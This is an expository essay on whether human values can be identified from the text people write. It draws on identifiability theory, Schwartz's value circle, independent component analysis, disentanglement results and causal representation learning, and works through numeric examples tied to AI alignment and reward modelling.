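# Are human values identifiable from the text people produce?

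## What does it mean to identify values from text?

Values, as psychologists use the word, are broad goals that people treat as important in their lives, such as security, kindness or success. Values shape what people write, and researchers in psychology and computer science often infer values from writing. *Growth First, Care Second?* (2026), a study of value preferences in everyday dilemmas, credits earlier work with showing that researchers can reliably extract value categories from text. Identifiability is a separate matter of whether an unlimited amount of writing would settle what the values are. If two different sets of values lead to the same text with the same probabilities, no amount of text gives a reason to prefer one to the other.

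This matters most when someone intends to act on the answer, as in AI alignment, the effort to make AI systems behave in line with human values. Much alignment research infers those values from people's choices or from their judgements about text. Smart, Ahmed and colleagues (2026), in *Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment*, read 94 papers from the field and found that most never define values and use preferences in their place. *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient* (2026) calls human behaviour incomplete evidence about values. Evidence can be incomplete because there is too little of it, which more data would fix. It can also be of a kind that leaves the question open however much is collected, and identifiability concerns this second problem.

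### Definitions

A latent variable is an unobserved quantity that shapes the data. A person's value profile, the importance they give to each of several values, is a vector of latent variables. The mixing function is the unknown rule that turns latent variables into data, here into text. Let θ be one complete guess about both the mixing function and the distribution of the latent variables, and let P(θ) be the distribution of text that follows from it. Hyvärinen, Khemakhem and Monti (2023), in *Identifiability of latent-variable and structural-equation models*, define a model as identifiable if P(θ₁) = P(θ₂) implies θ₁ = θ₂. Two guesses with the same P are observationally equivalent. The residual ambiguity is the set of changes to the latent variables that leave P unchanged.

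Their illustration is a coin. The bias of a real coin is identifiable because the share of heads reveals it after enough tosses. A computer can simulate a coin by drawing a number from a normal distribution with mean μ and standard deviation σ, and printing heads whenever the number is zero or more. The chance of heads then depends only on the ratio μ/σ. A mean of 1 with a standard deviation of 2 gives heads about 69 per cent of the time, and so does a mean of 3 with a standard deviation of 6. After a hundred tosses the observed share might be 64 or 73 per cent. More tosses reduce this estimation error, but they never help distinguish (1, 2) from (3, 6). The ratio is still identifiable. Dufour and Hsiao (2006) state the general rule that a function of the parameters is identifiable if every observationally equivalent candidate gives it the same value.

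*The Identification Zoo* (Lewbel, 2018), a survey of how economists use the term "identification", puts identification logically before estimation because it concerns what anyone could learn from unlimited data of a given type. More text of the same kind cannot remove an ambiguity that would remain even with unlimited text of that kind, but a different kind of data might. A good fit does not remove the ambiguity either. According to *Nonparametric Identification of Latent Concepts* (2025), maximum likelihood, the standard way of fitting such models, leads in the large-sample limit to a model that is observationally equivalent to the true one, meaning that it implies the same distribution of observed data. If many models are equivalent to the true one, a perfect predictor of text may be any of them.

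Partial identification falls between full recovery and none. The data narrow the hidden quantity to a set of possible values, but not to a single one. Lewbel gives the example of a household budget. If a survey records only the share of spending that goes on food, and that share averages 30 per cent, then the average share for clothing could be anywhere from 0 to 70 per cent. A larger survey would estimate the food share more precisely but would not narrow the range for clothing.

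### From a writer to a text

A text depends on more than its author's values. In a simple model, the writer's value profile *v*, beliefs *b*, abilities *a*, audience *r* and situation *s*, together with some randomness, produce the text *x* = *f*(*v*, *b*, *a*, *r*, *s*), where *f* is the mixing function. For example, someone who writes to a town council to oppose a road through a wetland may care about wildlife. Or they may care about the price of a nearby house and know that this council listens to arguments about wildlife. With enough skill, writers with either motive would produce the same letter.

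Hyvärinen and colleagues work with abstract random vectors, and nobody appears to have published a theorem on whether text identifies the values of the people who wrote it. Applying the existing theorems to writers is an extrapolation, and it can be no more reliable than the model of how people produce text. Lewbel's point that identification always requires a model, even in a pure experiment, applies here.

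### Three targets

"Identifying values" can mean finding out which value dimensions exist, where a person stands on them, or how the person trades them off when they conflict. Evidence that helps answer one of these questions can be useless for the others.

The best-known candidate for the list of dimensions comes from the psychologist Shalom Schwartz, whose *Basic Human Values* distinguishes ten values: self-direction (independent thought and action), stimulation (novelty and challenge), hedonism (pleasure), achievement (success by social standards), power (status and control), security, conformity (restraint of whatever might upset others), tradition, benevolence (care for people close by) and universalism (concern for all people and for nature). Schwartz arranges them in a circle. Neighbours such as power and achievement are compatible, because actions that serve one tend to serve the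 other, while values on opposite sides, such as stimulation and tradition, conflict.

Evidence about such a list has to come from how answers vary together across many people. *Constructing Schwartz values framework using the Rokeach values survey* recounts how Schwartz and Wolfgang Bilsky started from an older questionnaire and mapped the values, placing them closer together the more positively they correlated. The values formed a circle. Schwartz reports support for this structure in samples from 67 nations. Researchers in 18 countries also added items that they thought the survey had missed, but no eleventh value emerged. Still, Schwartz grants that no test can settle whether the list is complete. *Refining the theory of basic individual values*, by Schwartz, Cieciuch and colleagues, later divided the same circle into 19 values, so the number of dimensions depends partly on where researchers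 choose to divide a continuum.

To place one person on an agreed list of values, psychologists mostly use questionnaires, but some count words in the person's writing. Chen and Ye (2025), in *From Affect to Values*, translated an English dictionary of 1,068 value-laden words into Chinese, refined it, and used it to score people's writing. This approach assumes that the more significant a characteristic is, the more likely people are to express it in language. In the generative picture, this is a strong assumption about the mixing function, because it requires the counts to rise with *v* and not merely with *r* or *s*. Schwartz's observation that people with strongly ethnocentric peers find it hard to express universalism is a reason to doubt it. Asking readers to label the values in a text does not solve this problem, because even perfect agreement would show only what readers see in the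 text. Epstein, Jahanbakhsh and colleagues (2025), in *Whose Values?*, had people mark Schwartz's values in social media posts and found low agreement between them.

Identifying trade-offs requires another kind of evidence, choices in which values conflict. *Learning the Value Systems of Agents with Preference-based and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Holgado-Sánchez, Billhardt and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a driver choosing between two routes. The city route scores −1.8 on efficiency and −2.0 on sustainability; the highway scores −2.1 and −1.2. The driver gives efficiency twice the weight of sustainability, so the totals are −5.6 for the city and −5.4 for the highway, and the driver takes the highway. Someone who knew only that the driver values efficiency most would have predicted the city route.

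In the same example, a single choice reveals little about the driver's weights. Choosing the highway implies that the weight on efficiency is less than about 2.67 times the weight on sustainability, and any ratio below that fits equally well. This is partial identification, and further choices would narrow the range. But the weights also depend on units, as Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues warn. If efficiency is measured in units half the size, its scores double to −3.6 and −4.2, and a weight of 1 gives the same totals that a weight of 2 gave before, so whether efficiency counts as "twice as important" to the driver depends partly on the units.

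Many AI researchers look for a utility function rather than a list. A utility function assigns each outcome a number, with higher numbers for outcomes the person prefers. Its counterpart in machine learning is the reward function. In one common set-up, the Bradley–Terry model, the difference between two rewards determines the probability that a person prefers one item to the other. Utility functions are also ambiguous, because adding a constant to every number, or multiplying them all by the same positive factor, changes no choice, even between gambles. *Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment* (2026) notes that value functions that differ only in these ways count as the same, since they belong to what economists call a von Neumann–Morgenstern equivalence class.

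*The Specification Trap* (2025) raises a deeper doubt, taken from the philosopher Isaiah Berlin. If liberty, equality and mercy have no common measure, no consistent utility function can represent human values completely. This would differ from non-identifiability, where a true answer exists but the data don't determine it. If Berlin is right, there is no true answer for some pairs of values about how much of one is worth a given amount of the other.

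### A rotation that no sample can detect

The simplest case of non-identifiability among latent variables involves only two of them. Suppose two values, tradition and benevolence, vary independently across writers, each with a standard normal distribution (mean 0, variance 1). Suppose each writer's text gives two measurements, such as the rate of religious words and the rate of words about helping, both expressed as deviations from the average. In model A, the loadings (the weights that turn values into measurements) are [2, 0; 1, 1], so the rate of religious words equals 2 × tradition and the rate of helping words equals tradition + benevolence. The two measurements then have variances of 4 and 2, and their covariance is 2.

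Model B has the loadings [1.41, −1.41; 1.41, 0], where 1.41 stands for the square root of 2. Religious words now rise with tradition and fall with benevolence, and helping words depend on tradition alone. Religious words have variance 2 + 2 = 4, helping words have variance 2, and their covariance is 2. Both models therefore give the covariance matrix [4, 2; 2, 2]. Means and covariances determine a normal distribution, so the models assign the same probability to every possible sample.

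The two models give different values for the same person. A writer who scores 2 on both religious words and helping words gets 1 on tradition and 1 on benevolence under model A, but 1.41 and 0 under model B. A second writer, who scores 2 on religious words and 0 on helping words, gets 1 and −1 under model A, but 0 and −1.41 under model B. The two writers are therefore equal on tradition under model A but differ by 1.41 under model B. The distance between their profiles, however, is 2 under both models.

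Model B is model A with the latent axes rotated by 45 degrees, and any other angle would have worked equally well. Hyvärinen and colleagues explain the general case by counting. With ten values and ten measurements, there are 100 loadings to find from only 55 distinct variances and covariances. Fixing the units of the latent variables does not help, since both already have variance 1 here, and *Identifiability of latent variable models with flexible latent distributions* (2026) confirms that this sort of normalisation does not rule out rotations. In linear models, a departure from the normal distribution removes the ambiguity, but it is not enough when the mixing function is nonlinear and unrestricted.

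Xi and Bloem-Reddy (2022), in *Indeterminacy in Generative Models*, prove a theorem that shows where such ambiguities come from. A transformation of the latent variables cannot be detected from the data exactly when the permitted mixing functions can absorb it and it maps a permitted latent distribution to a permitted one. In the example, linear loadings can absorb any invertible linear map, but only rotations and reflections preserve the joint distribution of two independent standard normals, so only they remain undetectable. Each added assumption reduces the set of transformations that meet one of these conditions. The theorem assumes that different latent values give different data, and it excludes discrete observations except in very limited cases. Since text consists of discrete words, the theorem suits numerical summaries of text better than text itself.

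Schwartz's circle of values provides an example of this kind of rotation. The circle is usually summarized by two axes, openness to change against conservation and self-enhancement against self-transcendence. *Understanding values* (Schwartz, 2022) also sorts the values by whether they serve personal or social interests, and by whether they cope with anxiety or express growth. Openness and self-enhancement make up the personal half of the circle, while openness and self-transcendence make up the growth half. The personal–social and anxiety–growth axes are therefore roughly the usual pair rotated by 45 degrees. A map drawn from correlations fixes the distances between values, and rotating it doesn't change them, so any reason to prefer one pair of axes has to come from something other than the correlations.

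### Grades of recovery

Theorists usually prove that a model is identifiable only "up to" some class of changes, and the larger the class, the weaker the result. The table lists results roughly from strongest to weakest.

| Recovery of the value profile | What stays open | What one could then say about writers |
|---|---|---|
| Exact | Nothing | How much each value matters to each writer |
| Up to order and scale | Which coordinate is which value, its unit and its sign | How writers rank on one value, once other evidence names it and gives its direction |
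| Up to a linear map | Any invertible linear mixture of the coordinates | Linear predictions from the whole profile |
| As a block | Any invertible transformation within the group of values | Whether two writers differ in their values, but not in which ones |
| Not at all | Changes that mix values with beliefs, audience and the rest | Only what the assumptions already implied |

The rotation belongs in the third row because it is an especially mild linear map. The order of the third and fourth rows is debatable. A linear map over all the latent variables can mix values with beliefs, which recovery as a block rules out, but a block can be distorted nonlinearly, which a linear map rules out. There are also intermediate grades. *Causal Discovery beyond Conditional Independence* (2026) describes one theorem that recovers latent variables up to order and scale, and another that recovers each variable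 only up to its own invertible function.

Specialists tend to regard ambiguity in the order and scale of latent variables as harmless. *ICE-BeeM* (2020), a paper on identifiable neural networks, calls the order irrelevant and deals with scale by giving every latent variable the same variance. This is reasonable for separating mixed signals but less so for values, because Schwartz defines a person's values by their importance relative to one another. Comparing how much one person values security and achievement makes no sense if each is measured in an arbitrary unit. If all variances are set to 1, we can say that a writer is further above average on security than on achievement, but not that security matters more to that writer, because the average person may care far more about achievement. The normalisation therefore fails Lewbel's test, which is whether it leaves the quantities of interest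 unaffected.

How much a method must recover about writers' values depends on how its results will be used. Xi and Bloem-Reddy call a task identifiable if it gives the same result under every observationally equivalent model, even if the latent variables differ between those models. In the two-value example, grouping writers by the distance between their profiles is identifiable because a rotation preserves distances. Predicting what one of those writers would give up for tradition is not identifiable, because models A and B assign tradition different importance for that writer.

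## Why does unlimited text not fix the variables behind it?

No sample could reveal the rotation of tradition and benevolence because both values were normally distributed. If the latent variables have other distributions and the mixing function is linear, the data do reveal the rotation. Independent component analysis (ICA), developed from the 1980s onwards, relies on this to separate mixed signals, such as several voices recorded by several microphones. But if the mixing function can be any nonlinear function, the ambiguity returns and is much larger than a rotation.

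### Linear mixtures

Independent component analysis (ICA) assumes that the measurements *x* equal *As*, where *s* is a vector of independent latent variables and *A* is an unknown invertible matrix of loadings. Comon (1994), in *Independent Component Analysis, a new concept?*, defined the method as a search for the linear transformation that minimizes the statistical dependence between the components. Buchholz, Besserve and Schölkopf (2022), in *Function Classes for Identifiable Nonlinear Independent Component Analysis*, restate Comon's theorem: if at most one latent variable has a normal distribution, two such models that give the same data can differ only in the order, scale and sign of their latent variables.

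Pavan and Miranda (2018), in *On the Darmois-Skitovich Theorem and Spatial Independence in Blind Source Separation*, trace the proof to a theorem that Darmois and Skitovich published separately in 1953. If two weighted sums of independent variables are independent of each other, every variable that enters both sums must be normal. A rival model's latent variables may be weighted sums of the true ones, but they must also be independent, so any true variable that enters two of them must be normal. A single normal variable doesn't prevent recovery because, as Hyvärinen, Karhunen and Oja (2001) explain in *Independent Component Analysis*, it has no other normal variable to mix with. If three of ten values were normally distributed across writers, ICA would recover the other seven and leave those three mixed with one another.

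If tradition and benevolence are instead uniform between −1.73 and 1.73, a large sample can distinguish the two sets of loadings that no sample could tell apart before. Each value still has a mean of 0 and a variance of 1, and the variances and covariance of the measurements are still the same under both models. But under model A, the rate of religious words is twice the writer's tradition, so it is never more than 3.46 from the average. Under model B, it is 1.41 × (tradition − benevolence), and about 9 per cent of writers fall outside that range.

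More generally, the shape of the distributions provides the information about the loadings that covariances lack. A sum of independent variables is usually closer to normal than the variables themselves, so algorithms often look for the combinations of measurements that are least normal, which are likely to be the original variables.

The ambiguity of sign matters for values, although Hyvärinen, Karhunen and Oja call it insignificant in most applications in their textbook. Without other evidence, a high score on a coordinate could mean either great respect for tradition or very little. Independence is also a doubtful assumption here, because Schwartz built the circle of values from correlations between them.

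### Unrestricted mixtures

There is no particular reason to think that word choice depends linearly on values. Suppose instead that the mixing function may be any smooth function with a smooth inverse. In 1999 Aapo Hyvärinen and Petteri Pajunen proved that the problem, now called nonlinear ICA, always has infinitely many solutions. Their construction generalises one that Darmois gave in 1952, and it produces independent variables from any set of continuous measurements:

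1. Replace the first measurement by y₁ = P(X₁ ≤ x₁), the share of writers who score no higher than this one. These ranks are uniform between 0 and 1.
2. Replace the second measurement by y₂ = P(X₂ ≤ x₂ | X₁ = x₁), the writer's rank among those with the same first measurement. Ranks are uniform within every such group, so y₁ carries no information about y₂.
3. Rank the third measurement among writers who match on the first two, and continue in this way to the last.

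The result is a set of independent uniform variables. The steps are reversible, so a mixing function can turn these variables back into the original measurements. Hyvärinen and colleagues point out in their review that one can then stretch each variable to have any distribution. The new variables can therefore have exactly the same distributions as the true ones and still be different variables.

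Suppose tradition *t* and benevolence *b* are independent and uniform between 0 and 1. The first measurement counts religious and helping words together, x₁ = *t* + *b*, and the second counts only helping words, x₂ = *b*. Linear ICA would recover both values, because the mixture is linear and neither value is normally distributed. The construction instead gives y₁, the writer's rank on the total, and y₂, which for writers whose total is at most 1 is *b*/(*t* + *b*), the share of benevolence in the total. A writer with *t* = 0.2 and *b* = 0.6 gets 0.32 and 0.75, while a writer with *t* = 0.6 and *b* = 0.2 gets 0.32 and 0.25.

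These are two different theories of how people vary. In the first, writers vary separately in tradition and benevolence. In the second, they vary in how strongly they hold the two values overall and in the balance between them. The two writers differ on both variables in the first theory but on only one in the second. Both theories have two independent uniform variables and imply the same measurements for everyone. An analyst can reject the second theory by assuming that the mixing is linear, but not while allowing any smooth mixing.

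The construction also usually gives different variables if one takes the measurements in a different order. Since y₁ is only a relabelling of x₁, any observed variable could count as one of the hidden components if independence were the only test, a result that *Nonlinear ICA Using Auxiliary Variables* (2018) describes as absurd. Gresele, von Kügelgen and colleagues (2021) add in *Independent mechanism analysis, a new concept?* that the output is independent even if the true latent variables are not. Someone who fits such a model to a corpus and finds independent axes has therefore learned nothing about whether the writers' values are independent.

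### A rotation that grows with distance

A second way to produce false solutions is to transform the latent variables and leave the measurements alone. Buchholz and colleagues call a transformation *m* measure-preserving if it can move individual profiles around but leaves their overall distribution unchanged. For any such *m*, the data stay the same if the mixing function is changed to compensate.

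Suppose again that tradition and benevolence are standard normal. We rotate each profile (*t*, *b*) around the origin by 90*r* degrees, where *r* = √(*t*² + *b*²) is the profile's distance from the origin. The profile (1, 0) has distance 1, so it turns by 90 degrees and becomes (0, 1). The profile (2, 0) turns by 180 degrees and becomes (−2, 0).

The transformation does not change the distribution, because the density of the pair, exp(−*r*²/2)/2π, depends only on the distance *r* from the origin. Writers at a given distance are spread evenly around a circle. The transformation rotates each circle as a whole, so they stay evenly spread at the same distance. The new coordinates are therefore still independent and standard normal.

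The new mixing function *f*′ produces the same text by first turning a profile back by 90 degrees times its distance and then applying the old function *f*. The rotation *m* doesn't change the distance, so the backward turn undoes it exactly, and *f*′(*m*(*v*)) = *f*(*v*) for every profile *v*. The table uses the loadings of model A for *f*.

| Profile in the original model (tradition, benevolence) | Angle of rotation | Profile in the twisted model | Rates of religious and helping words in both models |
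|---|---|---|---|
| (0.5, 0) | 45° | (0.35, 0.35) | 1 and 0.5 |
| (1, 0) | 90° | (0, 1) | 2 and 1 |
| (2, 0) | 180° | (−2, 0) | 4 and 2 |
| (3, 0) | 270° | (0, −3) | 6 and 3 |

In the original model, these four writers differ only in how much they value tradition. The twisted model places them along a spiral, and the writer with the second-highest score on tradition now has the lowest. Rotating every writer by the same angle preserves the distances between them, but the twist does not. The writers at (1, 0) and (2, 0) are 1 apart in the original model and 2.24 apart in the twisted one.

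The example uses normal distributions for convenience, but Gresele and colleagues define a version for any smooth distribution of independent variables. It converts each variable to a normal one using percentiles, rotates the converted variables, and converts them back. With a fixed rotation of 45 degrees, a writer at the 84th percentile on tradition and the 50th on benevolence moves to about the 76th on both. This works whether or not the original variables are normal, so non-normality, which makes the variables identifiable in linear ICA, does not help here.

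*Challenging Common Assumptions in the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations* (Locatello, Bauer and colleagues, 2018) brought the result into machine learning. A representation is disentangled if each learned coordinate responds to only one underlying factor. The paper proves that for two or more independent latent variables with a density, infinitely many one-to-one transformations preserve the variables' distribution while making every new coordinate depend on all the old ones at almost every point. So if a method finds a representation that is perfectly disentangled under one model, there is an equivalent model under which the same representation is completely entangled. The method sees only the data, which are the same under both models, so it cannot find a representation that is disentangled under both.

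The theorem covers only independent latent variables, but Locatello and colleagues expect it to extend to dependent ones. Gresele and colleagues argue that it does, because when each observation is an independent draw, no fixed assumption about the distribution of the latent variables is enough to identify them. The problem therefore also applies to correlated values such as Schwartz's.

### What follows for values

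None of these theorems is about values, and applying them to writers also requires assuming that text depends on a vector of hidden traits through some unknown function. The nearest published application is *Debiasing Reward Models by Representation Learning with Guarantees* (Ng, Blöbaum and colleagues, 2025). It models the text that people judge as a mixture of latent variables, some of which reflect what the judges intend to reward. Citing Hyvärinen and Pajunen, the paper states that such variables are generally unidentifiable without further assumptions.

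If the extrapolation is right, a model can fit a corpus perfectly even though the axis its makers label "tradition" is a blend of tradition and benevolence, or represents tradition for some writers and benevolence for others. The mathematics is the same for values as for the other things that shape a text, so the same transformation could mix a value with a belief or with the writer's sense of the audience. For the letter to the council about the wetland, an axis could combine concern for wildlife with knowledge of which arguments the council likes, and the model would reproduce every letter as well as one that kept the two separate.

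We can predict text without knowing which variables produced it, because equivalent models give the same probabilities for what a new writer from the same population will write and for how a half-finished letter will continue.

The two models make different predictions about what would happen if a person's values changed. The writer whose profile is (1, 0) in the original model and (0, 1) in the twisted one uses religious words at a rate of 2 and helping words at a rate of 1. Raising tradition by one unit in the original model gives (2, 0), and the rates rise to 4 and 2. Raising it by one unit in the twisted model gives (1, 1), which corresponds to about (0.19, −1.40) in the original model. The rates fall to about 0.38 and −1.21, where the negative number means fewer helping words than average. Text from people whose values nobody has altered cannot show which prediction is correct. An experiment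 that changed someone's regard for tradition could, but its results would be a different kind of data.

The theorems show that equally good false solutions exist, but a method may still find the true one. Locatello and colleagues acknowledge that real data may have structure that a well-chosen method could exploit. *A Commentary on the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations* (2020) adds that some models may naturally converge to the true variables. However, it is hard to know when this has happened, because the false solutions fit equally well.

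Experiments from that period suggest that the problem also arises in practice. Locatello and colleagues trained more than 12,000 models with six methods on seven image datasets with known true factors. The random starting point and the settings seemed to matter more than the choice of method. The researchers also found no reliable way to pick out the good models without using the true factors, which nobody has for the values behind text.

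The impossibility result also assumes that the mixing function is unrestricted and that there is no side information, such as the order of observations in time or a label for each writer's community. Hyvärinen notes in *Publications*, an annotated list, that the 1999 paper itself included an identifiable version, obtained by strongly restricting the nonlinearity. Whether text meets such conditions is a separate question.

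### Does it matter that text is discrete?

One objection is that the Hyvärinen–Pajunen construction needs continuous measurements, whereas a text is a sequence of words. This is partly right. If 30 per cent of writers use a certain word and the rest do not, the ranks in step 1 take only the values 0.7 and 1, so they are not uniform and the construction fails as it stands. A text also cannot determine a continuous profile exactly. There are more points on a line than there are finite texts, so a noise-free rule from profiles to texts would have to give many profiles the same text. For the same reason, the invertible mixing function assumed in Ng and colleagues' first theorem can only be an idealisation when the latent variables are continuous and the observations are literal text.

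The relabelling argument survives, however. Let p(*x* | *v*) be the probability that a writer with profile *v* produces text *x*. The share of that text in the corpus is

P(*x*) = ∫ p(*x* | *v*) p(*v*) d*v*.

A new model can replace each writer's profile *v* with the twisted profile *m*(*v*) and give each text the same probability under *m*(*v*) that the old model gave it under *v*. If a writer at (2, 0) in the old model uses the word "duty" in 98 per cent of letters, a writer at (−2, 0) does so in the new one. The distribution of profiles and each writer's habits are unchanged, so every text keeps its probability. This holds whether *x* is a number, a word or a whole book. The theorem of Locatello and colleagues likewise places its conditions on the latent variables and allows any rule for producing the data from them.

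The ranking construction also works in reverse for discrete text. A random number between 0 and 1 determines the first word, according to how often texts begin with each word. Another determines the second word, according to how often each word follows the first, and so on to the end of the text. These independent random numbers reproduce any corpus distribution exactly, yet none of them is anyone's value.

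Text is discrete, which also adds some ambiguity. In the simulated coin, for example, a continuous number lay behind each toss, but only heads or tails came out. One text would usually show only which profiles are more or less probable, even to someone who knew exactly how profiles lead to words. Hyvärinen and colleagues make a similar point about noisy measurements and suggest that identifiability should then concern the probability distribution of the latent variables given the data.

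The objection therefore weakens the hopeful result, Comon's theorem, more than the discouraging one. The theorem assumes that the measurements determine the latent variables exactly, which literal text cannot do. Word rates in long texts come closer, since a rate in a 1,000-word text changes in steps of only 0.1 percentage points. Even so, linear ICA would apply to them only as an approximation.

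## Which assumptions make hidden variables recoverable, and does text meet them?

The analyst cannot detect the twisted model of tradition and benevolence because they have one undivided collection of texts and allow any smooth mixing function. Theorists have proved that latent variables become recoverable if either of these conditions changes. The analyst may know each text's period, have several texts by each author, or observe what happens when something alters a latent variable. Alternatively, the analyst may restrict the mixing function by assuming that each part of a text depends on only a few latent variables. These theorems are also about abstract variables, and most of the difficulties arise in applying them to writers.

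### Labels that shift the latent variables

An auxiliary variable is an observed label that shifts the distribution of the latent variables, such as the decade in which someone wrote a text. Khemakhem, Kingma and colleagues (2019), in *Variational Autoencoders and Nonlinear ICA*, proved that such labels can make a nonlinear model identifiable. In their model, the measurements *x* equal *f*(*v*) plus random noise, and *f* never gives two different profiles the same result. Given the label *u*, the latent variables are independent of one another, and each has a density of the form

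p(*v*ᵢ | *u*) ∝ Qᵢ(*v*ᵢ) exp[Tᵢ₁(*v*ᵢ)λᵢ₁(*u*) + … + Tᵢₖ(*v*ᵢ)λᵢₖ(*u*)].

The functions Q and T are the same for every label, and only the numbers λ change. A normal distribution fits this form with *v* and *v*² as the functions T, so *k* is 2 if both the mean and the variance change with the label, and 1 if only the variance changes.

The central condition is sufficient variability. With *n* latent variables, it requires *nk* + 1 labels whose λ vectors differ from one another in *nk* linearly independent directions. Ten values whose means and variances both change (*n* = 10, *k* = 2) therefore require 21 labels, such as decades or communities.

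Labels help because the mixing function is the same under all of them and cancels out of comparisons. Suppose tradition and benevolence are both standard normal in one decade, and in a second decade the variance of tradition is 4 but nothing else has changed. Without noise, a text by a writer with tradition *t* is ½ exp(3*t*²/8) times as common in the second decade as in the first. The ratio is 0.5 for *t* = 0 and 2.24 for *t* = 2 or −2. This ratio doesn't depend on benevolence or on how values turn into words, so the frequencies of texts in the two decades reveal *t*² for every writer. A third decade, in which the variance of benevolence is 4, reveals *b*² in the same way. The twisted model no longer fits, because its two coordinates would depend on each other in the second decade.

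If the two variances are equal in every decade, the twist is undetectable even with a hundred decade labels, because the density always depends only on a profile's distance from the origin.

In most cases, the order of the latent variables and a separate transformation of each one remain undetermined. Khemakhem and colleagues also prove that if the variables are normal and their means shift while their variances stay fixed, they can be recovered only as linear mixtures of one another. If communities differed only in how much their average member valued tradition and benevolence, we could therefore rotate both axes by 45 degrees, adjust the averages, and get the same texts.

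In one test, Khemakhem and colleagues simulated five latent variables under 40 labels, with 1,000 observations per label. The variables their method recovered had an average correlation above 0.95 with the true ones, while three methods that ignored the labels failed. They designed the simulated data to meet the theorem's conditions, so the test shows that the method works when those conditions hold.

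The first difficulty in applying the theorem to values is that it requires them to be independent within each label. The correlations behind Schwartz's circle also appear within countries, so sorting writers by country would not remove them. The theorem is easier to apply to two broad axes than to ten separate values. It might also help to choose between the usual axes and the pair rotated by 45 degrees, which correlations cannot do. If the spreads of openness and self-enhancement changed separately between communities, only the unrotated axes would stay independent in all of them. But the two axes would have to be independent within each community, not just uncorrelated.

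A second difficulty is that text is discrete. The published version of the paper claimed that the result covered discrete observations, but its authors later found an error in the proof and withdrew the claim. Their simulations still suggest that recovery is possible from discrete observations.

### Why an author's name is not enough

If an author's values never change, labelling texts by author is less informative than labelling them by community, even though authors differ in their values. Each author label then corresponds to a single profile rather than a distribution of profiles. The twisted model can give every author a new profile without changing what anyone writes, so the labelled texts will be consistent with it. With community labels, a rival model has to reproduce the spread of profiles within every community at once.

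If a writer's priorities vary from text to text, the writer's identity could serve as a label. The recovered variables would then describe what varies within a person, perhaps a mood or a passing concern, and not necessarily a lasting value.

Khemakhem and colleagues allow an earlier observation to serve as the label, so we might use an author's earlier letter. Two people who wrote the same earlier letter can still have different values, so this label leaves a distribution of value profiles. But that distribution will usually violate the independence assumption. For example, if the letter reveals only the sum of tradition and benevolence, then among people who wrote it, those with more of one must have less of the other. Several letters by the same person still help, but using them requires a different theorem.

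### Three texts by the same author

A latent-class model assumes that each writer belongs to one of *r* hidden types and that, given the type, the writer's texts are independent. Allman, Matias and Rhodes (2008), in *Identifiability of parameters in latent structure models with many observed variables*, built their results for such models on a theorem by Joseph Kruskal. For each of three texts, draw up a matrix with one row per type, listing the probability of every possible text from that type. The matrix's Kruskal rank is the largest number *I* for which every set of *I* rows is linearly independent. If

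*I*₁ + *I*₂ + *I*₃ ≥ 2*r* + 2,

then the distribution of the three texts determines the share of each type and its writing habits, leaving open only which type gets which name.

For example, suppose there are two types of writer, and we record only whether each of a writer's three letters mentions duty. In the first model below, 40 per cent of writers belong to a type that mentions duty in 80 per cent of letters, and the others mention it in 20 per cent. The second model has different types, but we cannot distinguish it from the first using one or two letters per writer.

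| | First model | Second model |
|---|---|---|
| Share of writers in the duty-minded type | 40% | 50% |
| Chance that a letter from this type mentions duty | 80% | 73.4% |
| Chance that a letter from the other type does | 20% | 14.6% |
| Writers who mention duty in a given letter | 44% | 44% |
| Writers who mention it in two given letters | 28% | 28% |
| Writers who mention it in all three letters | 20.96% | 19.92% |

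The third letter settles the matter. Let *p* and *q* be the two types' chances of mentioning duty. For any two types, the observed shares must satisfy

0.28 = 0.44(*p* + *q*) − *pq*

0.2096 = 0.28(*p* + *q*) − 0.44*pq*.

The only solution has *p* + *q* = 1 and *pq* = 0.16, which gives chances of 0.8 and 0.2, and the 40 per cent share follows. Each matrix has a Kruskal rank of 2 because the two types differ in every letter, so the ranks sum to 6, the minimum the condition requires. If the third text were a shopping list on which both types wrote the same things, its matrix would have a Kruskal rank of 1 and the condition would fail.

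Allman and colleagues show that three texts are enough for any known number of types, provided that no type's distribution of texts is a weighted combination of the others', with negative weights allowed. If each text gives only a yes or a no, nine texts are enough for ten types, except in cases that have probability zero.

This result suits writing better than the one about labels because it covers discrete data and doesn't require a text to reveal its author's type exactly. In the first model, a writer who mentions duty in all three letters has about a 98 per cent chance of belonging to the duty-minded type, and one who mentions it once has about a 14 per cent chance. Each type's habits are identifiable even though a given writer's type remains uncertain.

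However, the theorem applies only if we know the number of types in advance, and values probably vary by degree. Splitting each of ten values into high and low gives 1,024 types, and the theorem doesn't show which of them share a high regard for tradition.

Independence given the type is a strong assumption because the type has to account for everything the texts have in common. Three letters about the same road through a wetland share a topic and an audience as well as an author. Choosing texts on different topics and for different readers would remove some of what they share, but the author's dialect, education and beliefs would remain. The theorem would then recover a type of person, and values are only part of what distinguishes one type from another.

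Dropping the independence assumption does not avoid the problem either, because a single class with a complicated enough distribution could then generate the whole corpus. *Uncovering Latent Reasoning Strategies in Language Models* (2026) notes that classical theory gets unique answers by restricting the distribution within each class or by adding auxiliary observations. When a powerful pretrained language model generates the text within each class, those conditions generally fail, and many ways of dividing the corpus into classes fit it equally well.

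### Interventions on values that influence one another

Values may also affect one another. Someone who comes to care more about security may become more conformist as a result. Causal representation learning tries to recover both the latent variables and the influences between them. *Nonparametric Identifiability of Causal Representations from Unknown Interventions* (von Kügelgen, Besserve and colleagues, 2023) gives conditions under which this is possible when neither the influences nor the mixing function has a known form.

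Their theorems use several datasets, called environments, which share a smooth and invertible mixing function but differ through interventions, each of which changes how one latent variable arises. An intervention is perfect if it removes every influence of the other latent variables on its target. For two latent variables, one undisturbed environment and one perfect intervention on each variable are enough, provided that the disturbed and undisturbed distributions are not fine-tuned to each other. For any larger number of latent variables, if that number is known, two different perfect interventions on each variable suffice. To apply this result to ten values, an analyst would need twenty environments and would have to know which pairs of environments share a target, though not what the target is.

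The reason is again a cancellation. Suppose two interventions each stop security from affecting conformity but give conformity different distributions. The ratio of a text's frequencies in the two environments then depends only on the writer's conformity, because everything else cancels, including the mixing function. The theorem allows an intervention on security to change conformity as a side effect, as long as conformity still responds to security in the usual way.

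Imperfect interventions are generally not enough to recover the hidden variables. Suppose that conformity equals security plus a personal remainder, and that an intervention changes only the remainder. A rival model in which the hidden variables are security and the remainder, with no influence between them, fits the data equally well. We could not tell whether the second variable was conformity or only the remainder.

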